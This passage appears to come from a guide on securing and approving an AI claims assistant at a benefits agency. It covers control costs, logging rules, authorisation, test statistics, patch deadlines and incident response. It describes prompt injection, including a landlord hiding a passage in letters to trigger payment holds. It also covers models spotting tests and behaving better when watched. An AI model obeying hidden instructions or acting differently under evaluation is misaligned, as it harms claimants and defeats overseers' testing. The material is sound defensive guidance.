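Security controls also take up time and make systems less useful. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) counts checking delays, extra coordination and compliance work as part of a control's cost. An officer can estimate most of these from staff hours, assuming $60 an hour and 250 working days a year.

Caseworkers have to review each legitimate letter that an injection filter stops by mistake. If 600 letters arrive each day and the filter wrongly stops 1% of them, that is six reviews a day. At 15 minutes each, these reviews take 375 hours a year and cost $22,500. The mistakes also make 1,500 claimants a year wait longer for an answer, and some may miss a payment.

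The cost of human approval depends on how many actions need it. At three minutes each, checking ten payment holds and bank account changes a day costs $7,500 a year, and checking 200 actions a day costs $150,000.

Lost usefulness is easy to overlook because it does not appear in a supplier's quotation. Designs that keep documents away from the assistant's tools prevent it from finishing some tasks. Suppose this affects one claim in 50, and a caseworker needs 40 minutes to decide each of those claims instead of 15. At 600 claims a day, the agency would lose 1,250 hours a year, or $75,000.

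### The logging rule that most agencies could not meet

In August 2021, OMB told agencies in memorandum M-21-31 to keep far more detailed logs. Federal News Network traces the rule to the SolarWinds incident, in which attackers entered government networks through a supplier's software. OMB set three tiers of compliance and gave agencies two years to reach the highest.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 civilian agencies in *Cybersecurity* (2023). At the August 2023 deadline, three had reached the highest tier, three were at the lowest, and the other 17 had not reached any tier.

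Officials at 17 agencies cited a lack of money or other resources, and 17 agencies said they needed more storage. One agency collected over 7 terabytes of logs a day and would have had to collect 70 to comply, increasing a year of logs from about 2,600 terabytes to about 25,600. One official estimated that compliance would take more than nine years without extra money for contractors, and another said the agency would need to triple the size of the team responsible.

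The results look worse than they were because the scoring was all or nothing. One agency had met 98% of the requirements for the lowest tier but was still counted as not reaching any tier. OMB later acknowledged that the rule had improved agencies' basic logging. Agencies may therefore have gained much of the benefit even though most were officially failing.

GAO insisted that agencies needed to meet all the tiers, since missing logs could hide an attack. But all 19 of its recommendations on the subject were still open in May 2026, according to its online tracker. On 22 May, OMB withdrew the rule, saying that parts of it were "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". The new memorandum gives no figures for the cost of the extra logs or the losses they would have prevented. It measures progress by the share of systems at each level, which would have given the agency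 at 98% more credit.

OMB was right to stop demanding storage that agencies could not pay for, but its timing was poor. CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* quotes Nick Leiserson, a former White House cyber official, objecting that OMB scrapped the old rule before the new guidance existed. He predicted a gap of six months or more in which agencies would have little reason to budget for logging. He was right about the length of the gap, since agencies' first plans under the new rule were due 180 days after the old one ended. However, nobody has shown that agencies cut their logging during it.

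A benefits agency can avoid the same trouble by estimating the storage and staff it would need before it sets a logging requirement, and by starting with the logs that would help most in an investigation. Costs can also fall, as they did when CISA and Microsoft gave all federal agencies free access to more advanced logs after a 2024 trial.

### Reducing, transferring, accepting and avoiding risk

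Buying a control is only one way to deal with a risk. Section 3554 lists four ways to respond to supply chain risks, which are to avoid, mitigate, transfer or accept them. An officer can consider the same four for any risk to the assistant.

Mitigating, or reducing, a risk makes sense as long as each additional dollar spent saves more than a dollar. Avoiding a risk means leaving out the feature that creates it, such as the email tool. The agency can also avoid risk by eliminating low-value work instead of giving it to an agent, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest. If the agency makes claimants report every $5 change in rent, raising the threshold may be cheaper and safer than automating the reports.

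An agency can transfer some of the financial loss through insurance or a contract. A supplier that accepts liability up to $1 million would cover a tenth of the agency's own $10 million loss, but the payment would not reverse a family's eviction. The agency also stays legally responsible for systems that its contractors run.

Accepting a risk is reasonable when every remaining control costs more than it saves. In government, however, the official who accepts the risk usually does not bear the loss. The record of the decision should state residents' expected loss separately from the agency's. Otherwise, an official could approve a $6 million risk to claimants by describing it as a $2 million risk to the agency.

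### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out agents for almost everything a benefits office does. But the same guidance recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if everyone limited agents to low-risk tasks. The agencies also say that agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence. They probably expect many organisations to go further than they recommend.

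Choi's model gives the advice some theoretical support. He extends Gordon and Loeb's approach to an organisation that chooses how widely to deploy AI as well as how much to spend on security. More capable AI is more productive, but he assumes that organisations with weak access controls also give it more access, so a breach does more damage. Let q be the AI's capability, r the organisation's readiness to use it and k the scale of the loss. Once the organisation has chosen its best security budget, his profit formula implies a best level of deployment of

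q + r + 1 − 2√(kq)

as long as kq is at least 1. With r = 6 and k = 4, raising q from 1 to 4 lowers the best level from 4 to 3, so better AI is a reason to use less of it. If stronger access limits reduce k to 1, the same improvement in the AI raises the best level from 6 to 7.

The model does not show how often this happens in practice. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than the agents needed, and an IBM finding that 97% of organisations with AI-related security incidents lacked proper AI access controls. The IBM figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves out how many organisations without incidents also lacked those controls.

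Agencies also have to weigh the advice against the cost of doing without AI. The benefits agency's 600 daily claims take 150 hours of staff time with the assistant and 400 hours without it. Over a year, the difference is 62,500 hours, or $3.75 million. If the agency could not hire the extra staff, claimants would wait longer.

Nearly all of that saving comes from reading and drafting, which do not require an agent that acts by itself. Having caseworkers handle the ten daily payment holds and bank account changes themselves, at three minutes each, would cost about $7,500 a year. If giving the assistant those powers raised the yearly chance of a $40 million loss by one percentage point, the expected loss would rise by $400,000 a year. The agency should follow the advice for those two powers and let the assistant only suggest such changes. It should still use the assistant for drafting, with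 strong protection because the work involves medical evidence.

### Five controls in order of value

The officer can now rank the controls for the assistant as originally planned, which has an expected loss of $8 million a year. Suppose $4.8 million of this comes from wrongful actions, $2.4 million from leaks, and $0.8 million from disputes and slow recovery. The costs below include staff time and lost usefulness, and each row applies to an agency that has already bought the controls above it.

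| Control | Yearly cost | Further loss avoided | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers make all payment holds and bank account changes | $60,000 | $2,400,000 | $40 |
| One-task credentials and no email tool | $200,000 | $2,400,000 | $12 |
| Permission checks on every retrieval | $120,000 | $720,000 | $6 |
| Signed evidence records | $100,000 | $400,000 | $4 |
| Injection filter | $120,000 | $168,000 | $1.40 |

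These figures are based on the following assumptions. Caseworker control halves the loss from wrongful actions. One-task credentials and the removal of the email tool together prevent 60% of the remaining loss from wrongful actions and 40% of the loss from leaks. Permission checks halve the remaining loss from leaks, and evidence records halve the loss from disputes and slow recovery. The filter prevents 10% of the loss that still remains from wrongful actions and leaks.

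The order in which the agency buys controls affects how much each appears to be worth. Bought alone, the filter would prevent $720,000 of harm, or $6 for each dollar spent, and would rank above the evidence records. Bought after the other controls, it ranks last because they have already removed most of the harm it could prevent. A supplier that quotes its product's value in an unprotected system will therefore overstate its value in a well-protected one.

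The top of the ranking is much more reliable than the bottom. Even if caseworkers missed so many bad suggestions that their control prevented only 10% of the loss from wrongful actions, it would still save $8 for every dollar spent. But if the filter prevented 7% of the remaining loss instead of 10%, it would cost slightly more than it saved. The evidence records may be mandatory at the assistant's impact level, in which case the agency needs them regardless of their rank.

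All five controls together cost $600,000 a year and reduce the expected loss from $8 million to about $1.9 million. Without them, the expected loss is more than twice the $3.75 million the assistant saves in staff time, so the agency should not run it. The controls bring the total of loss and protection down to about $2.5 million, which makes the assistant worth having. If the original expected loss were above about $13 million a year, the assistant would not be worth having even with the controls, so the officer should check that estimate before comparing filters.

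## Testing, approving and monitoring the system

The five controls will save as much as the officer expects only if they work as well as she assumed. Someone who did not build them has to test them. A senior official then has to decide whether the agency may run the assistant with the remaining risk.

### What the official signs

US agencies call this decision an authorisation to operate. NIST's glossary entry *security authorization (to operate)* defines it as a management decision by a senior federal official to let a system run and explicitly accept the risk.

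The official who approves the system works from the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, a list of unfixed faults with dates for fixing them, and a short summary. If the system holds personal information, the agency's senior privacy official reviews these documents first. The approving official has to consider the risk to individuals and other organisations as well as to the agency, and can refuse approval.

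When the agency fixes a fault, the assessors test again and add the new result to their report. They keep the original result, so the official can see what was wrong at first. Each remaining fault needs either a dated plan for fixing it or the official's acceptance of it as residual risk.

A sample memo from the US tax agency, IRS's *Authorization to Operate / Attestation of Security Assessment*, has a space for accepting the residual risk and another for terms and conditions. Its standard wording says only that the official has reviewed the results and finds the risk acceptable. For the benefits assistant, the official should write something more specific, for example:

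- He accepts an expected loss of about $1.9 million a year, roughly three-quarters of which would fall on claimants.
- The assistant may read, draft and suggest. It may not place payment holds, change bank accounts or send email.
- The approval ends after six months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend introducing agents in stages, with more access and independence at each stage and a way to revoke both. The first approval might cover ten caseworkers who use the assistant only for drafts. The official can then review six weeks of real results before letting it correct a rent figure.

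He can refuse some proposals before reading any test results. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises considering an agent only when the intended outcomes are clear, the limits on its decisions are explicit, somebody is accountable, and staff can test and monitor the risks throughout the agent's life. A proposal to "use agents to transform claims handling" would fail because it gives neither a clear outcome nor explicit limits on the agents' decisions.

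### Control lists that are still drafts

An assessor usually works through an official list of controls. For AI, the most relevant federal lists are unfinished.

NIST is preparing AI overlays for its SP 800-53 catalogue. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting and modifying controls, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents might specify how quickly a credential must expire. When NIST renamed the project COSIS on 20 October 2026, it had released a concept paper and an outline for predictive models, but no complete overlay for any of its five planned uses. A supplier who advertises an agent as "COSIS-compliant" is therefore claiming to meet a standard that does not yet exist.

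The Cyber AI Profile, draft IR 8596, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Megas and colleagues divided it into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first is directly relevant to whether the benefits assistant is safe to run. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026 and NIST held three working sessions in April and May, but the status on the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, is still "Reviewing Comments".

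MITRE finished its SAFE-AI framework in April 2025. It maps threats to AI systems onto controls already in SP 800-53, so an assessor can look up a threat such as poisoning and find which controls to examine. It is a useful guide but not a federal requirement.

An agency can start without waiting for the overlays by using the SP 800-53 controls for the system's impact level, which NIST describes as a common foundation for managing risk to AI systems. It can then use SAFE-AI to find the AI threats that each control should address, and take measures for agents from the Five Eyes guidance. Where none of these offers a convincing control, as with prompt injection, the agency needs a test of its own.

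### One pass condition for each objective

Before testing starts, the officer should write the pass conditions and get the official to agree to them. Otherwise, a disappointing result may look acceptable once the launch date is close. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Objective | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Testers submit 2,200 attack documents, revising them as they learn | The assistant takes no action outside the caseworker's task |
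| Confidentiality | Testers with ordinary accounts ask 300 questions aimed at a restricted file about an invented claimant | No answer contains anything from the file |
| Authentication | Testers send 300 requests with expired, stolen or wrong-task credentials | The case system refuses every request |
| Nonrepudiation | An auditor picks 60 past actions at random | The records alone show who requested and approved each one, and which model version acted |
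| Availability | A manager switches off the assistant for one team without warning | The team resumes urgent work within four hours and finishes its share of the day's urgent claims |

Each condition describes a result, because an agency could meet a condition such as "The agency has installed a filter" with a filter that does not work. The assistant must meet all five conditions, since even perfect availability would not make up for leaking a claimant's medical report.

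The testers should use a copy of the system that has the same model, tools and settings as the live one but contains invented claimants. They should also have the design documents and the assistant's instructions, because a patient attacker could eventually work out much of this, and testers would waste most of their time rediscovering it.

### What 300 clean attempts prove

Suppose the testers try 300 attack documents and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

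(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

Even a 1% success rate can let several attacks through each year, because the assistant reads a lot of documents. If it reads 2,000 a day, every day of the year, and 1 in 1,000 is hostile, it will process 730 hostile documents a year, and about 7 of them would work.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate | Successful attacks a year at that rate |
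|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 36 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2 |
| 2,200 | 0.14% | 1 |

The last column is an upper limit, and the true number might be zero. But an official who signs after 300 clean attempts accepts that it could be as high as seven a year. If he would accept only one, the testers need about 2,200 clean attempts.

A single success in 300 attempts raises the limit to about 1.6%, or between 11 and 12 attacks a year. If the agency fixes that fault, it has to start the count again, because the other 299 attempts tested the system as it was before the fix.

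The attempts also have to differ from one another. If the testers try ten kinds of attack 30 times each, they learn a lot about those ten kinds and much less about others. Even if the ten were chosen at random from everything attackers might use, it would still be plausible that 26% of all kinds work. An assessor's report that gives only the total number of attempts doesn't show this, so the official should ask how many kinds there were.

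### Attackers who adapt and models that notice

The calculation is valid only if the test documents are a fair sample of what the system will receive, and real attackers have every reason to send something different. A fixed set of attacks is a poor sample because, in the published tests described earlier, attacks written for a particular target succeeded far more often than ready-made ones.

An attacker can also reuse whatever works. If one letter in 2,200 fools the assistant in testing, the officer should allow for a higher success rate in real attacks, because the person who finds that letter can send it every day. The assistant must therefore fail the integrity test if even one attack succeeds.

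The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that existing tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording, and only partly reproduce real conditions. Testers should therefore report their effort as well as their score. The official can learn more about a determined attacker from a statement like "Two experienced testers with full design documents found nothing in ten days" than from a success rate. The agency should keep every attack that has ever worked and rerun them all after each change, though passing shows only that old faults have not returned.

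The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Invented claimants tend to have tidy files, round incomes and names like "Test Claimant 4", so the tests may be easy to detect. Suppose the model detects half of 300 attempts as tests and resists them all. Only the other 150 attempts provide evidence, and the highest plausible success rate doubles to 2%. If the model detects 90% of them, that rate is 9.5%. The officer does not know what share of tests the model detects, so she cannot simply correct for it.

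She can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real closed cases, changing the identifying details but keeping the spelling mistakes and missing pages. She can also add a few test documents to the live queue each week, with invented case numbers that the case system will not pay. If the assistant resists attacks in the laboratory but follows their instructions in the live queue, the laboratory results are a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

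Controls outside the model do not have this weakness. For example, the case system rejects an expired credential whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. An official should therefore have more confidence in the authentication result than in the integrity result, and more confidence in an assistant that lacks a dangerous tool than in one trained not to misuse it.

### Watching the live system

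The logging rules that OMB issued in May 2026 require each federal agency to write a plan for continuous event monitoring and for threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The last four tasks all depend on staff looking back through the records.

The most useful events to monitor in the benefits assistant are the actions it attempts but fails to complete. If the system blocks a request to open another claimant's file, the control has worked, but something still prompted the request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving priority to cases where a safeguard intervened or a human reviewer refused approval. They also recommend monitoring for changes to agents' privileges, differences between an agent's stated and actual actions, and unusual performance, which can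 indicate that someone has tampered with a component.

Staff need to know what is normal before they can notice anything unusual. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 suggestions a week and caseworkers normally reject 4% of them, or 40. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 6 (one standard deviation). A week with 60 rejections is more than three standard deviations above normal, so somebody should review the rejected suggestions. A week with 10 is also unusual, and may mean that the assistant has improved or that caseworkers have stopped reading its suggestions.

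### Changes that call for a new test

A test result applies to the system that the testers used. After a change, the officer has to decide which results still hold.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Anything that depended on the model's behaviour | Integrity, confidentiality and the comparison on closed cases |
| The agency adds a tool | The list of actions an attacker could cause | The impact rating, then integrity and authentication |
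| A new source supplies documents | Who can put text in front of the model | Integrity |
| The index covers more files | Who can see what | Confidentiality |
| The logging software changes | The records are complete | Nonrepudiation |
| The agency cuts staff | Caseworkers can manage without the assistant | Availability |

An agency knows when it adds a new tool, but it may miss a supplier's unannounced update, so it should run the comparison on closed cases every night. If it uses 300 cases and an update changes 1% of outcomes, there is about a 95% chance that at least one case will come out differently (1 − 0.99^300). Software should compare the decisions rather than the wording, which varies even without an update, and staff should first measure how often decisions vary when nothing has changed. The nightly set should also include some old attacks, because an update could weaken the model's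 resistance to them without affecting how it handles honest claims.

If a change gives the assistant a new power, the official should sign again. For smaller changes, he can just receive the new results, as long as he has said in advance which changes count as small.

### Patching and Directive 26-04

An attacker may not need to manipulate the model if the server it runs on has a known flaw. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix such flaws. CISA (2026) warned that AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on systems that lack it.

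The deadline depends on four facts: whether CISA lists the flaw as already exploited, whether strangers can reach the machine over a public network, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether it gives partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations:

| Listed as exploited | Publicly exposed | Can be automated | Deadline if control is partial | Deadline if control is total |
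|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

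The check for intruders matters because fixing a flaw does not remove anyone who has already used it to get in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that the deadline for a fix can change with the circumstances. If an agency takes an exposed server off the internet, for example, the deadline for fixing an unlisted flaw that allows automated, total control moves from three days to 60.

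Starting 7 December 2026, agencies must follow the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026) will apply corresponding rules to its certified cloud services from the same day. Those services must assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't. Services that are not ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027. The deadlines bind other contractors only if they are in their contracts, so the officer has good reason to include them in the contract for the assistant.

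Langflow, the workflow program mentioned earlier, returned to CISA's list on 7 July because of a new flaw, with a deadline of 10 July for fixing it. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026), the flaw let any logged-in user run another user's workflow. In a benefits office, a clerk with access only to letter templates could have started a colleague's payment workflow. The NIST record has given both 1.9.1 and 1.9.2 as the first safe version, so a careful agency would install 1.9.2. *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* (Paganini, 2026) reports another Langflow listing in August.

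Short deadlines also apply to non-AI software. In late October, CISA gave agencies until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a language many websites run on. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, adds that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

A three-day deadline conflicts with the earlier advice to wait about three days before installing a new version, in case an attacker has tampered with it. For a flaw on CISA's list, the agency should skip the wait but still verify the file's signature, try the fix on the test system and run the nightly cases. It can then install the fix the next day.

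Meeting every deadline would still leave the assistant open to prompt injection, which has no complete patch.

### A landlord's letters

Suppose a caseworker notices that the assistant has suggested payment holds for three tenants of the same landlord. Each suggestion cites a letter from the landlord that has no visible mention of a hold. He wants the building empty, so he hid a passage in the letters to trigger the holds, hoping the tenants would fall behind on rent.

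1. **Revoke credentials.** Within minutes, the security team cancels the assistant's long-term key and every short-lived credential issued with it. The team then checks that the case system really refuses the assistant, since some software keeps accepting a permission it checked earlier.
2. **Stop the agent.** Staff pause the queue and cancel overnight jobs and background processes. They leave the server switched on.
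3. **Preserve evidence.** They copy the server's memory, which would vanish if the power went off, then the assistant's notes, the index, the letters and the logs. They also ask the supplier to keep its own records, because a contract with short retention may otherwise delete them that week.
4. **Switch to the fallback.** Caseworkers start the manual procedure, with urgent claims first.
5. **Notify.** The officer tells the authorising official, the privacy official, the supplier and any agency that relies on the affected records. Legal deadlines vary with the place and the data, so the agency's plan should list them in advance, with names and telephone numbers.
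6. **Correct the cases.** The evidence records show that the assistant read the landlord's letters during 70 tasks and suggested 31 holds, of which caseworkers placed 11. Staff release the 11 holds, pay what the claimants missed and write to them. They also reread the other 59 cases, because the passage may have distorted a summary without leading to a hold.

Inside Privacy describes CISA's recommended timetable for responding to a serious flaw that attackers are already using. An agency works out what might be affected within two hours, collects evidence and installs the fix within 24 hours, starts containing the damage between 6 and 24 hours, and produces a written report within 72 hours. It also sets up a way to communicate that does not depend on systems the attacker may control, so the benefits office should not coordinate its response through a chat program that the assistant can read.

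CISA advises caution about containing an intruder too early, since this can destroy evidence or warn him. Containment is more urgent when an agent is still working. At 2,000 documents a day, the assistant would read about 500 more in six hours, and cancelling a credential destroys no evidence. The landlord may notice that his letters have stopped working, but getting his tenants their money is more important than surprising him.

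Before restarting the assistant, staff have to remove the letters from the index and delete anything in its notes that came from them. They add the hidden passage to the collection of old attacks, run the integrity test again and ask the official to sign again. He may decide that caseworkers need a better approval screen first, because they accepted 11 of the 31 false suggestions.

The agency should rehearse all this. It would be useful to measure how long the case system keeps accepting requests after the order to revoke. Staff should also send a test warning to the agency's public security address to see how long it takes to reach somebody who can act. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's warning sat in a mailbox for almost 36 hours.

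### When approval was only paperwork

Dates often reveal problems with an approval. An official who signed on the day the assessors delivered 200 pages probably did not read them. If the pass conditions were written after the test results, someone may have written them to fit the results.

A test report with no failures is another bad sign. Competent testers nearly always find problems in a new system, and the report should still list them after they are fixed. If the agency can produce only a clean final version, either the testing wasn't rigorous enough or somebody removed the original findings.

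The reviewer should compare the model version in the test report with the one now running, and the tools listed in the approval with those the assistant can call today. She should then check the list of unfixed faults. If the deadline for fixing a fault has been moved four times, the agency has accepted that fault without anyone signing for it.

The memo may contain only the standard sentence, with the terms and conditions left blank. An official who had thought about the assistant would have set at least one limit. The reviewer can ask the signing official who would lose most if the assistant failed, and what result would make him switch it off. If he refers both questions to the supplier, nobody in the agency has accepted the risk.
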